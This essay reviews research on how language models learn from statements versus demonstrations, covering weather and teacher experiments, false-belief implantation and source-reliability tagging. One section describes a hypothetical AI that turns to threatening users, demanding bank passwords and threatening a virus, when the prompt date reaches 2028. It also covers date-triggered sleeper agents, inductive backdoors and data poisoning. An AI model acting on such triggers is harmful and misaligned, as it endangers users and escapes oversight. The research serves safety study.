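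The biographies contain two conflicting stated facts about the same person. In the teacher task, a stated fact conflicts with a tendency across a continent, which the model may compute in a different place. Comparing the odds of "Female" and "Male" after each layer in models trained with and without the statement about Italy would show where the statement takes effect. A difference in early layers would suggest that the statement has changed how the model represents Italy, while a difference only in the last layers would look more like the competition between facts in the biographies.

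## Predictions for future and unseen dates

Meinke and Evans had to leave Italy's teachers out of the profiles to make Italy a held-out case. Future dates are held out automatically, because no training set contains examples from after its own collection. A model writing about next year can only extrapolate from past examples or rely on statements about the future.

Extending the past is usually a good guess, since London next July will probably be much like London last July, and it is hard to improve on. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) trained small models on successive months or years of data, such as news articles and yearbook photos, then tried to predict the next model from the sequence. None of their methods consistently beat keeping the latest model, even though that model went out of date, and sometimes the best step along the trend was backwards. They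 concluded that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future can differ from the past in any way. A statement that temperatures will rise by 1°C supplies one such assumption.

### Why the experiments used sun and rain

A test of the London example would have to find a small shift in a noisy quantity. Suppose that daily highs at a given time of year have a standard deviation of 4°C. Suppose also that a model trained on the climate statement writes reports for 2050 that are 1°C warmer, on average, than those of a model trained without it. The number of reports needed from each model is

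n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 250

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it if the shift is real. With only 20 reports from each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.3°C, which is larger than the shift.

Even 250 is optimistic, because it assumes that the model fully accepts the statement. In the teacher task, the largest GPT-3 model moved only about a seventh of the way in log-odds. If the London model moved a seventh of a degree, the required number would be 49 times as large, or more than 12,000 reports from each model.

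The experiments avoid this problem because each weather report begins with "Sunny" or "Rainy", and reading the probabilities of these two words involves no sampling noise. The remaining noise comes from differences between training runs.

### Weather by month and by year

Meinke and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 davinci, the 175-billion-parameter model, on 300 short weather reports written by GPT-4. Each prompt named a month, as in "Weather report from January:". They left out reports for November and December, then added statements that one of these months was sunny and the other rainy. The statements about each month had 200 phrasings, half affirmative ("Almost all days in [MONTH] were sunny") and half negative. In a later version, the prompts named years instead of months.

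| Pattern in the reports | Prediction for unseen dates without statements | Effect of statements, in nats | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain increases steadily from January to December | Between the values for October and January | 0.34 ± 0.17 | 20 |
| Rain alternates from month to month | Alternation does not continue | 0.33 ± 0.24 | 20 |
| Rain alternates from year to year | Alternation continues, except around 2020 | −0.01 ± 0.22 | 4 |

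In the first experiment, the chance of sun fell in a straight line from 80% in January to 20% in December. (Half of the runs reversed the trend.) Continuing the line past October gives sun on about 25% of November days and 20% of December days. The model trained only on reports instead interpolated between October and the following January, which gives about 47% for November and 64% for December. It evidently treated the months as a cycle, with December just before January, which is sensible for weather and arguably better than continuing the line.

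But it also means that this experiment barely tested a conflict. The model had no firm prediction for the two months, so the statements had little to contradict. An effect of 0.34 nats would take a model from 47% to 56%, which is a larger change in percentage points than it would produce from 20%, but only because the pattern left the model uncertain.

The second experiment has the same weakness. The chance of rain was 80% in odd months and 20% in even ones, or the reverse. The models matched these rates from January to October but did not extend the alternation to November and December. The statements again had an effect of about a third of a nat.

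Meinke and Evans then switched to years, because odd and even may be a more natural distinction for numbers than for months. The models continued the alternation for years outside the range of the reports. Of the three weather experiments, this was the only one in which the demonstrations led to a clear prediction for the unseen dates, and the only one in which the statements had no effect. Adding realised statements, which should have made the others more credible, left the effect at 0.00 ± 0.20.

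### Why the statements about years may have failed

Meinke and Evans call the null result surprising and offer no explanation. It may be due to chance. The effects for alternating years and alternating months differ by 0.34 nats, and the two published margins of error combine to about 0.33, so the difference is only just significant. The margin for the years also comes from only four runs. If each run counts as one data point, a t-test, which allows for the small sample, would widen that margin from 0.22 to about 0.36, and the interval would then include an effect as large as the one for months.

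If the null result is real, a calculation suggests that the clarity of the pattern isn't enough to explain it. Suppose a learner gives every statement a trust of r = 0.2, and a statement puts the chance of sun at 90%. When the pattern predicts 20%, the learner's prediction rises to 34%, a shift of 0.72 nats. When the pattern predicts 80%, the prediction rises to 82%, a shift of 0.13 nats. The average shift is 0.43 nats, compared with 0.32 for a month that starts at 50%. A learner that trusted statements about years and months equally would therefore show a larger average effect for years. The teacher task also supports this conclusion, since its patterns were just as clear and its statements still worked. Davinci must have given less weight to the statements about years or failed to connect them with the prompt.

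One reason could be that years are numbers. Tokenizers often split dates into pieces, and *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) found that heavy splitting was associated with accuracy drops of up to 10 percentage points on uncommon dates, including future ones. If a model does not distinguish 2031 from 2032 well, sentences that call one sunny and the other rainy would largely cancel out. However, davinci did distinguish odd years from even ones well enough to continue the pattern, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found only a weak correlation between splitting and accuracy in English date arithmetic (−0.17, compared with −0.97 in Hausa). Training a model on a statement about a single year and then testing it on neighbouring years would show whether the statement's effect spreads to them.

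The wording may also have mattered. The sentences about months were in the past tense, and the paper doesn't print the ones about years. If those were also in the past tense, any sentence about a future year would have described that year as already over. Models have a strong tendency to match tense to the year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and looked at the next word. The models preferred "was" or "were" for early years and "is", "are" or "will" for later ones. The change came, on average, within 0.85 years of the end of the model's pretraining data.

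This border may help explain why davinci's predictions were erratic for years around 2020. Meinke and Evans suspected that this was because its pretraining data ended near then, and OpenAI gave October 2019 as the end date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) saw a related effect in other models, which became worse at predicting New York Times articles from early 2020, when the web data in their training collection ended. A model may treat weather reports for years after the border differently from earlier ones because they read more like forecasts than records.

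The cutoff can't fully explain the erratic predictions, because they disappeared when the fine-tuning reports ended in an earlier year, even though davinci had just as little training data about 2020. Perhaps predictions become erratic only when the fine-tuning examples also end near the cutoff, so that the model has no examples of how to continue past it.

### A coup in 2028

Meinke and Evans were concerned with a more serious kind of prediction. In their hypothetical scenario, a model's pretraining data include documents from 2023 stating that advanced AIs will stage a coup in 2028 by threatening humans with annihilation. The developer then fine-tunes the model on dated conversations, none later than 2023, in which it helps people with their taxes or with integrals. On 1 January 2028, a user asks for writing advice. The model would give the advice if it continued the pattern in those conversations,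 but if it followed the documents, it might demand the user's bank password and threaten to release a deadly virus.

This case is like the London example, but with higher stakes. The conversations correspond to the old weather reports, and the documents about the coup correspond to the climate papers.

AI safety researchers use the term "treacherous turn" for when an AI system behaves well until it has the power to overcome humans and then turns against them. They usually have in mind a system that hides its plans during testing. The model in the 2028 scenario could change its behavior without a hidden plan, by using its fine-tuning documents to predict what an AI would write in 2028. It could pass every test before then, unless someone put a date of 2028 or later in the prompt.

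According to Meinke and Evans, people can monitor a model's reasoning for signs of a harmful plan if the model writes out its steps before it answers. But if it infers the threat from the date through out-of-context reasoning, the steps exist only in its parameters and internal activity, and its behaviour could change without warning.

Their experiments tested only part of this scenario. The teacher task showed that statements can pull a model away from a pattern in a case the demonstrations leave out. But the statements had no effect in the task with years, which is closest to the scenario. All the statements were also in the fine-tuning set alongside the demonstrations, whereas in the scenario they come from pretraining and the harmless conversations come afterwards.

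The largest gap between the experiments and the scenario is that the experiments' demonstrations always included the answer that the statements called for, while no conversation in the scenario contains a threat. The effect sizes suggest that it would be difficult to produce a wholly new behaviour this way. If a harmless assistant opened one reply in a million with a threat, the 0.58 nats from the medical refusal task would raise that to 1.8 in a million. An even chance would require 13.8 nats, about 24 times as much. This assumes that a statement shifts the log-odds of a very rare answer by the same amount as those of a common one, which nobody has shown.

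### Models that behave differently in a given year

Developers can train a model to change its behaviour with the year. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the models had been trained on examples of both behaviours, so they did not have to infer anything about 2024.

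*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment closer to this scenario. The researchers fine-tuned a model only on benevolent goals matching those of the Terminator in the second film of the series, where a robot from the future protects a boy. In the first film, which takes place in 1984, a robot of the same type comes to kill the boy's future mother. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted that robot's malevolent goals. It must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

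Here, a year in the prompt did bring out behaviour opposite to what every fine-tuning demonstration showed. This makes the 2028 scenario more plausible than the weather results alone suggest.

The comparison is limited because the fine-tuning gave the model the role of a character whose conduct in 1984 is famous, while an ordinary assistant has no such role. The model's knowledge of the films also probably came from a mixture of plot summaries, reviews and dialogue, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from statements about the first robot and how much from examples of how it talks. Meinke and Evans could isolate the effect of their statements by training a second model without them, but removing the Terminator from a large model's pretraining data would be difficult.

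### Does a model act on the date it is given?

The 2028 scenario also depends on the model using the date it is given. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model may report the year correctly without adjusting its verb tense to match. They gave a 1-billion-parameter model each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. After fine-tuning that had included a year in the system prompt, the model correctly named the current year 94.6% of the time. But the point at which it switched from "was" to "is" or "will" moved to the right year in only 1.7% of cases, and always stayed between 2019 and 2030.

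Larger models did better, but unevenly. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B always named the right year and switched tense in the right year 53.3% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is the same size, named the right year 29.6% of the time and switched tense in the right year 25.6% of the time.

Fine-tuning also affected the model's stated year and its use of tense differently. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the fine-tuning data by a fixed amount, such as 200 years forwards or backwards, the model gave the current year as the shifted year or one within a year of it. The year at which it changed tense matched the target in only one of eight cases. Editing the model's parameters directly could bring that year to within six years of every target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023.

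These results resemble the conflict between statements and demonstrations. The year in the prompt is a statement, while the link between years and verb tenses is a pattern learned from an enormous number of sentences. A model in 2028 might therefore give the correct date when asked, while its other date-dependent behaviour stays the same. Verb tense may be an extreme case, since few patterns in English are so common. How an assistant treats its users comes largely from fine-tuning and could be easier to change.

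Models also have trouble with the indirect consequences of a date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The models changed their answers correctly about 82.5% of the time for direct questions, such as who the US president was, but only 19.2% of the time when an event after the cutoff affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them began after the cutoff.

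Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better on the indirect questions. Averaged over two versions of the instructions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model that answers directly. The 2028 scenario also requires a model to reason in steps, from the date to the coup and from the coup to its own reply. If a model needs to write these steps down, developers may be able to see them. The comparison is only suggestive, because Gao and colleagues asked models to ignore knowledge, whereas the scenario requires them to use it.

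### Telling the past from the future

A model might not need a date if it can recognise events that happened after its training. In 2024, Price and colleagues found in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* that simple classifiers could distinguish past from future events with about 90% accuracy, using only the models' internal activity. They also trained models to show a hidden behaviour when the prompt contained headlines from after the models' training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations was effective at removing this behaviour, at least in the fairly small models they tested.

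Models' statements about their own cutoffs are less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared models' stated training cutoffs with the dates their developers give. Claude Sonnet 4's stated cutoff was April 2024, nine months before the date Anthropic gives, and Claude 3 Opus's was 2021 instead of August 2023. A model that places its cutoff too early could treat events in its training data as future events.

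Some models have rejected the correct date. The news site Storyboard18 reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 kept giving the year as 2024 in an exchange with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, by the programmer Jeff Kaufman (2026), described similar trouble even when the model could search the web. The model's written reasoning dismissed real news from 2026 as satire, fiction or a test. In one case the prompt gave the correct date, and the reasoning treated this as further evidence of a test. The model still nearly always produced a reasonable answer.

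These are anecdotes about one model, but they add a possibility that the 2028 scenario leaves out. A model that reads "1 January 2028" might conclude that the conversation is fictional or a test. It could then behave especially well because it expects an evaluation, or play the rebellious AI because it takes the conversation for a story. For the same reason, a developer who tests a model in 2026 with a date from 2028 can't be sure that the model would react the same way if the date were real.

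Training a model on statements about events after its cutoff can make it more willing to treat those events as real. One group of false facts in *Believe It or Not* concerned such events, including Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. When asked open-ended questions about these events, the original Llama 3.3 70B declined to answer about half the time, saying that they came after its cutoff. After fine-tuning on synthetic documents about them, it declined about 20% of the time. These claims were plausible, and nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. The result may not extend to a claim about a coup by AI systems, which is a much less ordinary event and would conflict with a clear pattern in a model trained on years of harmless conversations.

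## When a model gives a statement more weight

Statements vary greatly in how much they change a model's output. Hundreds of sentences about sunny and rainy years had no measurable effect on davinci, while hundreds about teachers more than quadrupled the odds Llama-2 7B assigned to the stated gender. Some of this variation may come from noise, or from how well each model learned the sentences. But an ideal learner would also treat statements differently, because some are better supported by evidence than others.

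### True statements about demonstrated cases

Meinke and Evans tried to supply such evidence with realised statements, which a model can check against the demonstrations. In principle, this could greatly increase a statement's effect. Suppose the training data include sentences about teachers in five European countries, which the profiles confirm, and a sixth about Italy. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the source being careful or careless. A careful source names the right gender 95% of the time, and a careless one picks at random. Each confirmed statement multiplies the odds that the source is careful by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Five of them multiply the odds by about 25, which raises the probability from 50% to 96%. If the learner also assumes that one country in twenty is an exception to its continent's pattern, its trust in the statement about Italy (r in the weighting formula)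 rises from 0.12 to 0.42, and the statement's effect grows from 0.47 to 1.37 nats.

The realised statements in the teacher task were weaker evidence than this, because none of them was about an exception to a continent's pattern. The profiles also only loosely confirmed that "almost all" teachers were of one gender, since the actual rate was 80% and a typical country had about three profiles.

The table gives the average effect, in nats, of statements about held-out cases, with and without realised statements in the training data.

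| Task and model | Without realised statements | With realised statements |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers, GPT-3 0.4B | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Teachers, GPT-3 1.3B | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Teachers, GPT-3 6.7B | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Teachers, GPT-3 175B | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Teachers, Llama-2 7B | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| Teachers, Llama-2 13B | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Teachers, davinci-002 | 0.46 ± 0.39 | 0.35 ± 0.40 |
| Medical refusals, Llama-2 7B Chat | 0.58 ± 0.36 | 0.42 ± 0.36 |

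The effect rose in all six models of the main teacher experiment, though by only 0.12 to 0.15 nats in the four largest. If the models' results were independent, chance would produce six rises once in 64 tries, but the results may not be independent if the models shared datasets. The effect fell for davinci-002 and in the refusal task, but the intervals overlap so widely that neither fall is good evidence that realised statements weaken the effect.

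The refusal task also gave the model little to learn from. Each demonstrated topic had one demonstration, and Meinke and Evans added only 200 statements about these topics, compared with about 1,600 about held-out topics. If they spread the 200 evenly, each of the 24 demonstrated topics got about eight phrasings. That may be too few for the model to connect a statement about knees with a refusal to discuss knees.

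Even where the effect rose, the model may not have treated the statements as more reliable. Realised statements can also teach a model how the words in the statements relate to the profiles, as they perhaps did in the control without "male" and "female". The test on capital cities suggests that this partly explains the increase, since a model that treated the statement about Italy as more reliable should also have changed its profiles from Rome. Averaged over the six models, realised statements increased the effect by about a third for countries but only a sixth for capitals. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the effect tripled for countries but rose only from 0.12 to 0.15 for capitals.

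### Learning which source to trust

All the realised statements were true, so the models had no basis for relying on one kind of statement less than another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave a model one reliable and one unreliable source, then tested whether it made more use of new information from the reliable one.

The researchers worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and with facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias, so a training question might be "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Separate training examples, which they called definitions, linked aliases to names. Each had a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model could not have learned during pretraining to give one more weight than the other.

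The first stage of training included questions and answers alongside the definitions. Definitions with one tag always named the right person, while those with the other always named a wrong one, for instance linking an alias to Socrates when the answers were about someone who had lived in the UK. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, all correct regardless of tag, so a model that ignored the tags would afterwards answer questions about the new aliases equally well for either tag.

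The model did better on the aliases with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. Its loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags, which means it had learned both sets of text equally well but used the reliably tagged set more. In the teacher task, by contrast, a small effect could mean either low trust or poor learning.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nothing in the second stage rewards the model for treating the tags differently. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in Llama-2 7B, in a small model trained from scratch on a number task, and in an image classifier. Word order mattered, as it does in the reversal curse. If the definitions put the name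 before the alias, the model could hardly use them to answer whom an alias stood for.

The team then made the tags less dependable. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. As the tags became more informative, it increasingly favoured definitions with the reliable tag. At 95%, when asked whom an alias stood for, the model gave the name from a false definition with the reliable tag more often than the name from a true definition with the unreliable tag. It did so even though it had trained on five questions and answers about each alias, which contradicted the false definition and supported the true one. Statements rarely outweigh examples about the same case, but this test favoured statements because it asked for a name, and only the definitions contained names.

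On the same direct question, the model did better with definitions that had a third, entirely new tag than with those that had the reliable tag, even though the reliable tag had a perfect record. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain the result, though the reliable tag did better than the new one when they merged the two stages into one.

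### Why a tag might change what a model learns

The best-supported explanation is gradient alignment. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction called its gradient. If the push from a definition also improves the model's answers to questions about that alias, the gradients of the definition and the questions are aligned. Training on small batches is thought to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different examples agree, so the first stage may have produced stronger alignment for definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment for aliases the model had not yet trained on and found the predicted difference. The effect also faded as they increased the batch size, but this result is harder to interpret because the model's general performance declined too.

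Alternatively, the model may store definitions from the two sources differently and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones. The team trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered questions about an alias. When definitions were in the usual word order, the classifiers could not identify the alias's tag. So the model probably does not retrieve the tag and use it to determine how much weight to give the definition. If so, the tag has its effect mostly during training.

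A model might also come to read the tags as "this is true" and "this is false". To test this, the researchers replaced the tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage. The "is" definitions then helped the model more than the "is not" definitions on questions asking for a name, but not on questions about attributes such as nationality. Ordinary negation, whose meaning the model knew from pretraining, made less difference on the attribute questions than a random string that had earlier marked unreliable definitions.

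Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial datasets, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to real text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) later found that putting a fixed string in front of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them, but "useful" depended on how often a subject came up, not on accuracy. In *Believe It or Not*, changing the people and institutions in the synthetic documents made no difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the implanted beliefs on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that presents the false fact in technical prose, so a mismatch in style may explain it.

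These results are compatible because the random tags had a record of right and wrong answers in the training data, whereas a famous institution in a synthetic document had only its name. If the record determines how much weight a model gives a statement, an attacker could publish many true statements in a recognisable format and then add a false one. Nobody seems to have tested this on a large model.

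### Do models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

After the teacher results appeared, a reader suggested that training might implement something close to Bayesian reasoning. Evans doubted this, noting that GPT-3 and Llama-2 models of similar ability responded differently to the same data, and that realised statements should affect a Bayesian learner considerably but seemed to have less effect than expected.

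The point about realised statements seems stronger, because different pretraining might explain the gap between the model families. In the calculation above, five confirmed statements add 0.9 nats to the effect of the sixth, while the largest GPT-3 model gained 0.12 from all its realised statements. But the expected gain depends on the learner's assumptions. It would be almost zero for a learner that assumed sources were usually right about typical countries and unreliable about exceptions, or for one that already trusted the source fully.

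Evans admitted that he did not know how to define the correct answer. A Bayesian learner needs prior beliefs, and a language model's would presumably come from pretraining. The reader proposed that researchers could, in principle, count how often the training text mentions men and women of each profession in each country, then adjust for the reliability of the sources. But developers rarely publish their training data, so researchers would have to use samples of similar open datasets.

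A base model learns to predict text, whether or not the text is true. If conservative and liberal websites describe teachers differently, the best prediction depends on which kind of site the text seems to come from. The reader expected models to be roughly Bayesian about the prompt and their memory separately, but to give the prompt too much weight when combining them. Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic results fit that expectation, since the models relied too little on their priors.

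Researchers can calculate the right answer when they control all the data a model has seen. Small networks trained from scratch on artificial data often come close to it, as Nguyen and colleagues' regression networks did. Large pretrained models are less consistent, even when the evidence is in the conversation. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* tested whether models follow Bayes' rule when they update their estimates of a user's preferences during a conversation. Training on examples brought a model closer to Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. If models need training to do this within a conversation, they are unlikely to do it perfectly with sentences scattered through their training data.

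The direction of an update is easier to test than its size. One could repeat the teacher task with realised statements that are true 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. A Bayesian learner should respond more to the statement about Italy as the others become more accurate, whatever its prior. Keeping the number of statements about teachers fixed would help to separate trust from familiarity with the format.

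### Claims that contradict what the model knows

Bayes' rule also requires stronger evidence for a less plausible claim. *Believe It or Not* tested this with 24 false claims in four groups. It usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents about one claim and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents described a world in which the claim was true, with background and supporting arguments.

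| Type of claim | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held firmly; a strict probe took all such claims for true ones |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held firmly; the probe missed three of five |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survived challenges, but the probe detected it |
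| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and the probe detected it |

The strict probe was a classifier trained to detect any consistent difference between false and true claims inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts the model already knew. They trained the classifier on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The classifier could have detected a side effect of training instead of disbelief, but the implanted true facts make this less likely.

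The probabilities a model gave to answers before fine-tuning were a good predictor of how strongly it would believe a claim afterward. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning and recorded how much probability it put on the false answers. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in final belief between claims. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was a much weaker predictor.

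This correlation is partly built in, because the tests measure the model's final belief, not how far it moved. If the documents shifted every claim by the same number of nats, claims that started out more plausible would still finish higher. The direction-adjusted effect avoids this problem because it measures only the change. So the correlation shows that plausible claims are easier to implant, as they should be, but not that the model treats the evidence for them differently.

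Implausible claims also needed more text. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, but belief in the most obvious falsehoods kept rising up to 40,000 documents. When the researchers used only 2,000 different documents and repeated them to keep the amount of training constant, plausible claims were believed as much as before, but agreement with one obvious falsehood in response to open questions fell from 80% to 50%. The extra documents, like the 200 paraphrases, added little real evidence.

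In tests on models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, implanted claims were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones. Longer reasoning also made little difference. Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, still treated the implanted claims as true when the researchers let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told it to look for contradictions. In one case it mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose the implanted 450°F. A current model might therefore keep following a false statement from training even when it can reason about it.

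The same issue arises in the teacher task. If a model had learned in pretraining that most teachers in Italy are women, sentences saying so should have influenced it more than sentences saying most are men. Meinke and Evans trained models on both versions but published only averages. Separate results for each version would show whether prior knowledge made a statement more effective.

### Belief or role-play

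A model that consistently answers as if a claim were true might only be role-playing. The essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current tests can't distinguish role-playing from belief. It considers testing with harmful claims, on the theory that a model would refuse to role-play a belief it thought dangerous, but concludes that this does not fully solve the problem.

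*Believe It or Not* offers partial evidence on whether a trained model believes a claim or only pretends to. An untrained model told to pretend that a claim was true did well on simple questions but abandoned the claim when asked to examine its reasoning. Models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim. This rules out the kind of pretence that an instruction produces, but training could produce a more persistent kind. For predicting behaviour, the difference between belief and pretence matters mainly if something could make the model stop pretending.

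The prompted models failed in much the same way even when they weren't told to pretend. The researchers had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim and kept the most convincing one. The model then used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it in a debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to close this gap with training. Each training document followed a system prompt stating the fact that the document took for granted, so that the model would learn to accept facts from system prompts. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs were still weaker under repeated challenge than those from training on a single fact. The comparison is uneven because the single-fact models were trained on 10,000 documents about their fact, and the others on only 200 to 500 about each of theirs.

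Lampinen and colleagues found that a model uses a fact more easily when it is in the prompt than when it was learned in training. But a fact from training can be harder to override.

### How far an accepted claim spreads

Varied documents matter most when a task is only indirectly related to the claim. *Believe It or Not* compared training on paraphrases of one description with training on documents from many different prompts, keeping the total at 40,000. Paraphrases worked about as well for direct questions, but much worse for tasks such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs from its oven temperature. The 200 phrasings in the teacher task were also paraphrases of a single claim, and the task measured their effect on a quite different kind of text. More varied documents about Italian schools might have had a larger effect.

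The form of the text may matter too. *From Style to Facts* (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on the same kinds of facts in different formats and found that the models generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles. In *Believe It or Not*, synthetic conversations worked about as well as documents, as long as the model trained on the user's messages as well as the assistant's. Neither result favours the bare declarative sentences that Meinke and Evans used.

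Training on a claim can also change a model's unrelated beliefs. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared two Llama-3 models after training on synthetic documents. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs changed in the expected direction, but unrelated ones changed too. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related beliefs did not always change much either. Testing only related questions would have made the smaller model seem better at working out what a claim implies.

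A model may accept a claim without acting on it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these topics, but not when asked loosely related questions or given practical tasks. The study trained other models on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views. Their answers changed less as the questions moved further from politics, but the training still affected their results on a task that measured gender bias.

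In *Believe It or Not*, implanted facts did affect practical tasks, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks were different. If the implanted fact is that cakes bake at 450°F, the model has an obvious number to use in code for a smart oven. It is less clear how a fact about factory farming should affect a task that never mentions animals. The political conversations were also demonstrations as much as statements, because they showed the models how someone with certain views talks.

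## Learning a procedure from one instruction instead of many examples

A model that learns a fact about factory farming or oven temperatures still has to work out how that fact affects a given task. A program's source code leaves much less to work out because it specifies every step. The code is still a statement rather than a demonstration, since it doesn't show the result for any particular input. A model can memorise a program without being able to run it, just as it can memorise a sentence about Italy without changing the teacher profiles it writes.

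*Programming by Backprop*, by Cook and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026), tests whether models can carry out a program that they have seen only as text in their training data. The title refers to programming a model by training it on the program. "Backprop" is short for backpropagation, the calculation used to work out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss.

### Two losses and two orders of training

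Many of the programs are short arithmetic functions with invented names. For example, Blaankle adds a number to itself and returns the absolute value, so Blaankle of −3 is 6.

The training data contain two kinds of text. In one, the reply to a prompt q contains a function's source code c. In the other, a question x asks the model to apply a function to an input, and the reply y works out the answer. The two losses are

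instruction loss = −Σ log p(cᵢ | q, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

execution loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Training uses two next-token prediction losses, an instruction loss summed over a function's source code and another summed over worked answers. The functions under test have source code in the training data but no worked answers, so only the instruction loss applies to them. That loss does not reward the model for correctly evaluating one of these functions, such as Blaankle, at −3.

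Suppose the training data includes worked answers for another function, zibble, but not for Blaankle. In the order that Cook and colleagues call proactive, the model first trains on the source code and worked answers for zibble and many other functions, which can teach it how code relates to results in general. It then trains on Blaankle's code alone. The test question names Blaankle and gives an input but doesn't include the code.

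In the retroactive order, the model first trains on the source code of all the functions, including Blaankle, and then on worked answers for zibble and other functions, but not Blaankle. If it can compute Blaankle afterwards, practice with the other functions must have made the stored code usable. Wu and colleagues saw something similar when their models memorised pairs of names and only later learned what connected them. The retroactive order is also closer to how developers usually train models, first on a large amount of text and later on chosen tasks.

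Both orders worked better than mixing all the data. In the arithmetic experiments, the mixture did almost as well as the proactive order when each piece of code appeared often enough. Cook and colleagues suggest that a mixture wastes some of the early training on code, because the model has not yet learned how code relates to results. The same may be true of the teacher task, where Meinke and Evans put the statements and profiles in one fine-tuning set. Training on profiles and true statements about the same countries before the statements about Italy might have produced a larger effect.

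### What the models could carry out

In the arithmetic experiments, Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters could all compute at least some functions they had seen only as code. Accuracy rose with model size, and larger models needed fewer functions to learn from. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well after training on 100 different functions as the 1-billion-parameter model did after 800. Training on more worked answers for functions like zibble also improved accuracy on functions like Blaankle.

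Models did better when they could write out the steps, especially on longer functions. When it had to answer directly, without written steps, the smallest model could do almost nothing. Only these direct answers count as out-of-context reasoning in Evans's sense.

Some functions applied one invented function to the result of another, so the model had to recall three separate pieces of code. The Llama models sometimes succeeded when they wrote out the steps, but never when they answered directly. GPT-4o had some success even when it answered directly, which is surprising because Balesni and colleagues had found that it could not combine two invented facts from fine-tuning. Practice in executing code may explain the difference. GPT-4o may also have done some hidden computation, which outsiders can't check because they can use the model only through OpenAI's service.

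Source code worked much better than plain language for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though the plain-language descriptions were complete and accurate. Blaankle, for instance, was described as doubling an input and returning the absolute value. Code's strict structure may make it easier to turn into a procedure, or this model may have seen a lot of code in pretraining. Either way, ordinary sentences such as those about Italian teachers may be a relatively poor way to change what a model does.

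The training also needed variety, but it was enough to vary the prompt and the words before the code in the reply, without varying the code itself. The chatbot experiments of 2023, by contrast, had needed hundreds of paraphrases of the descriptions themselves.

Cook and colleagues also used exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They gave the models worked answers for 500 programs and only the source code for another 100. In the proactive order, training on the 500 considerably improved accuracy on the 100, probably because the models had seen most of these programs in pretraining. Training on the source code of the 100 then improved it further. The arithmetic functions give cleaner evidence because they had made-up names, such as Blaankle, that the models could not have known beforehand.

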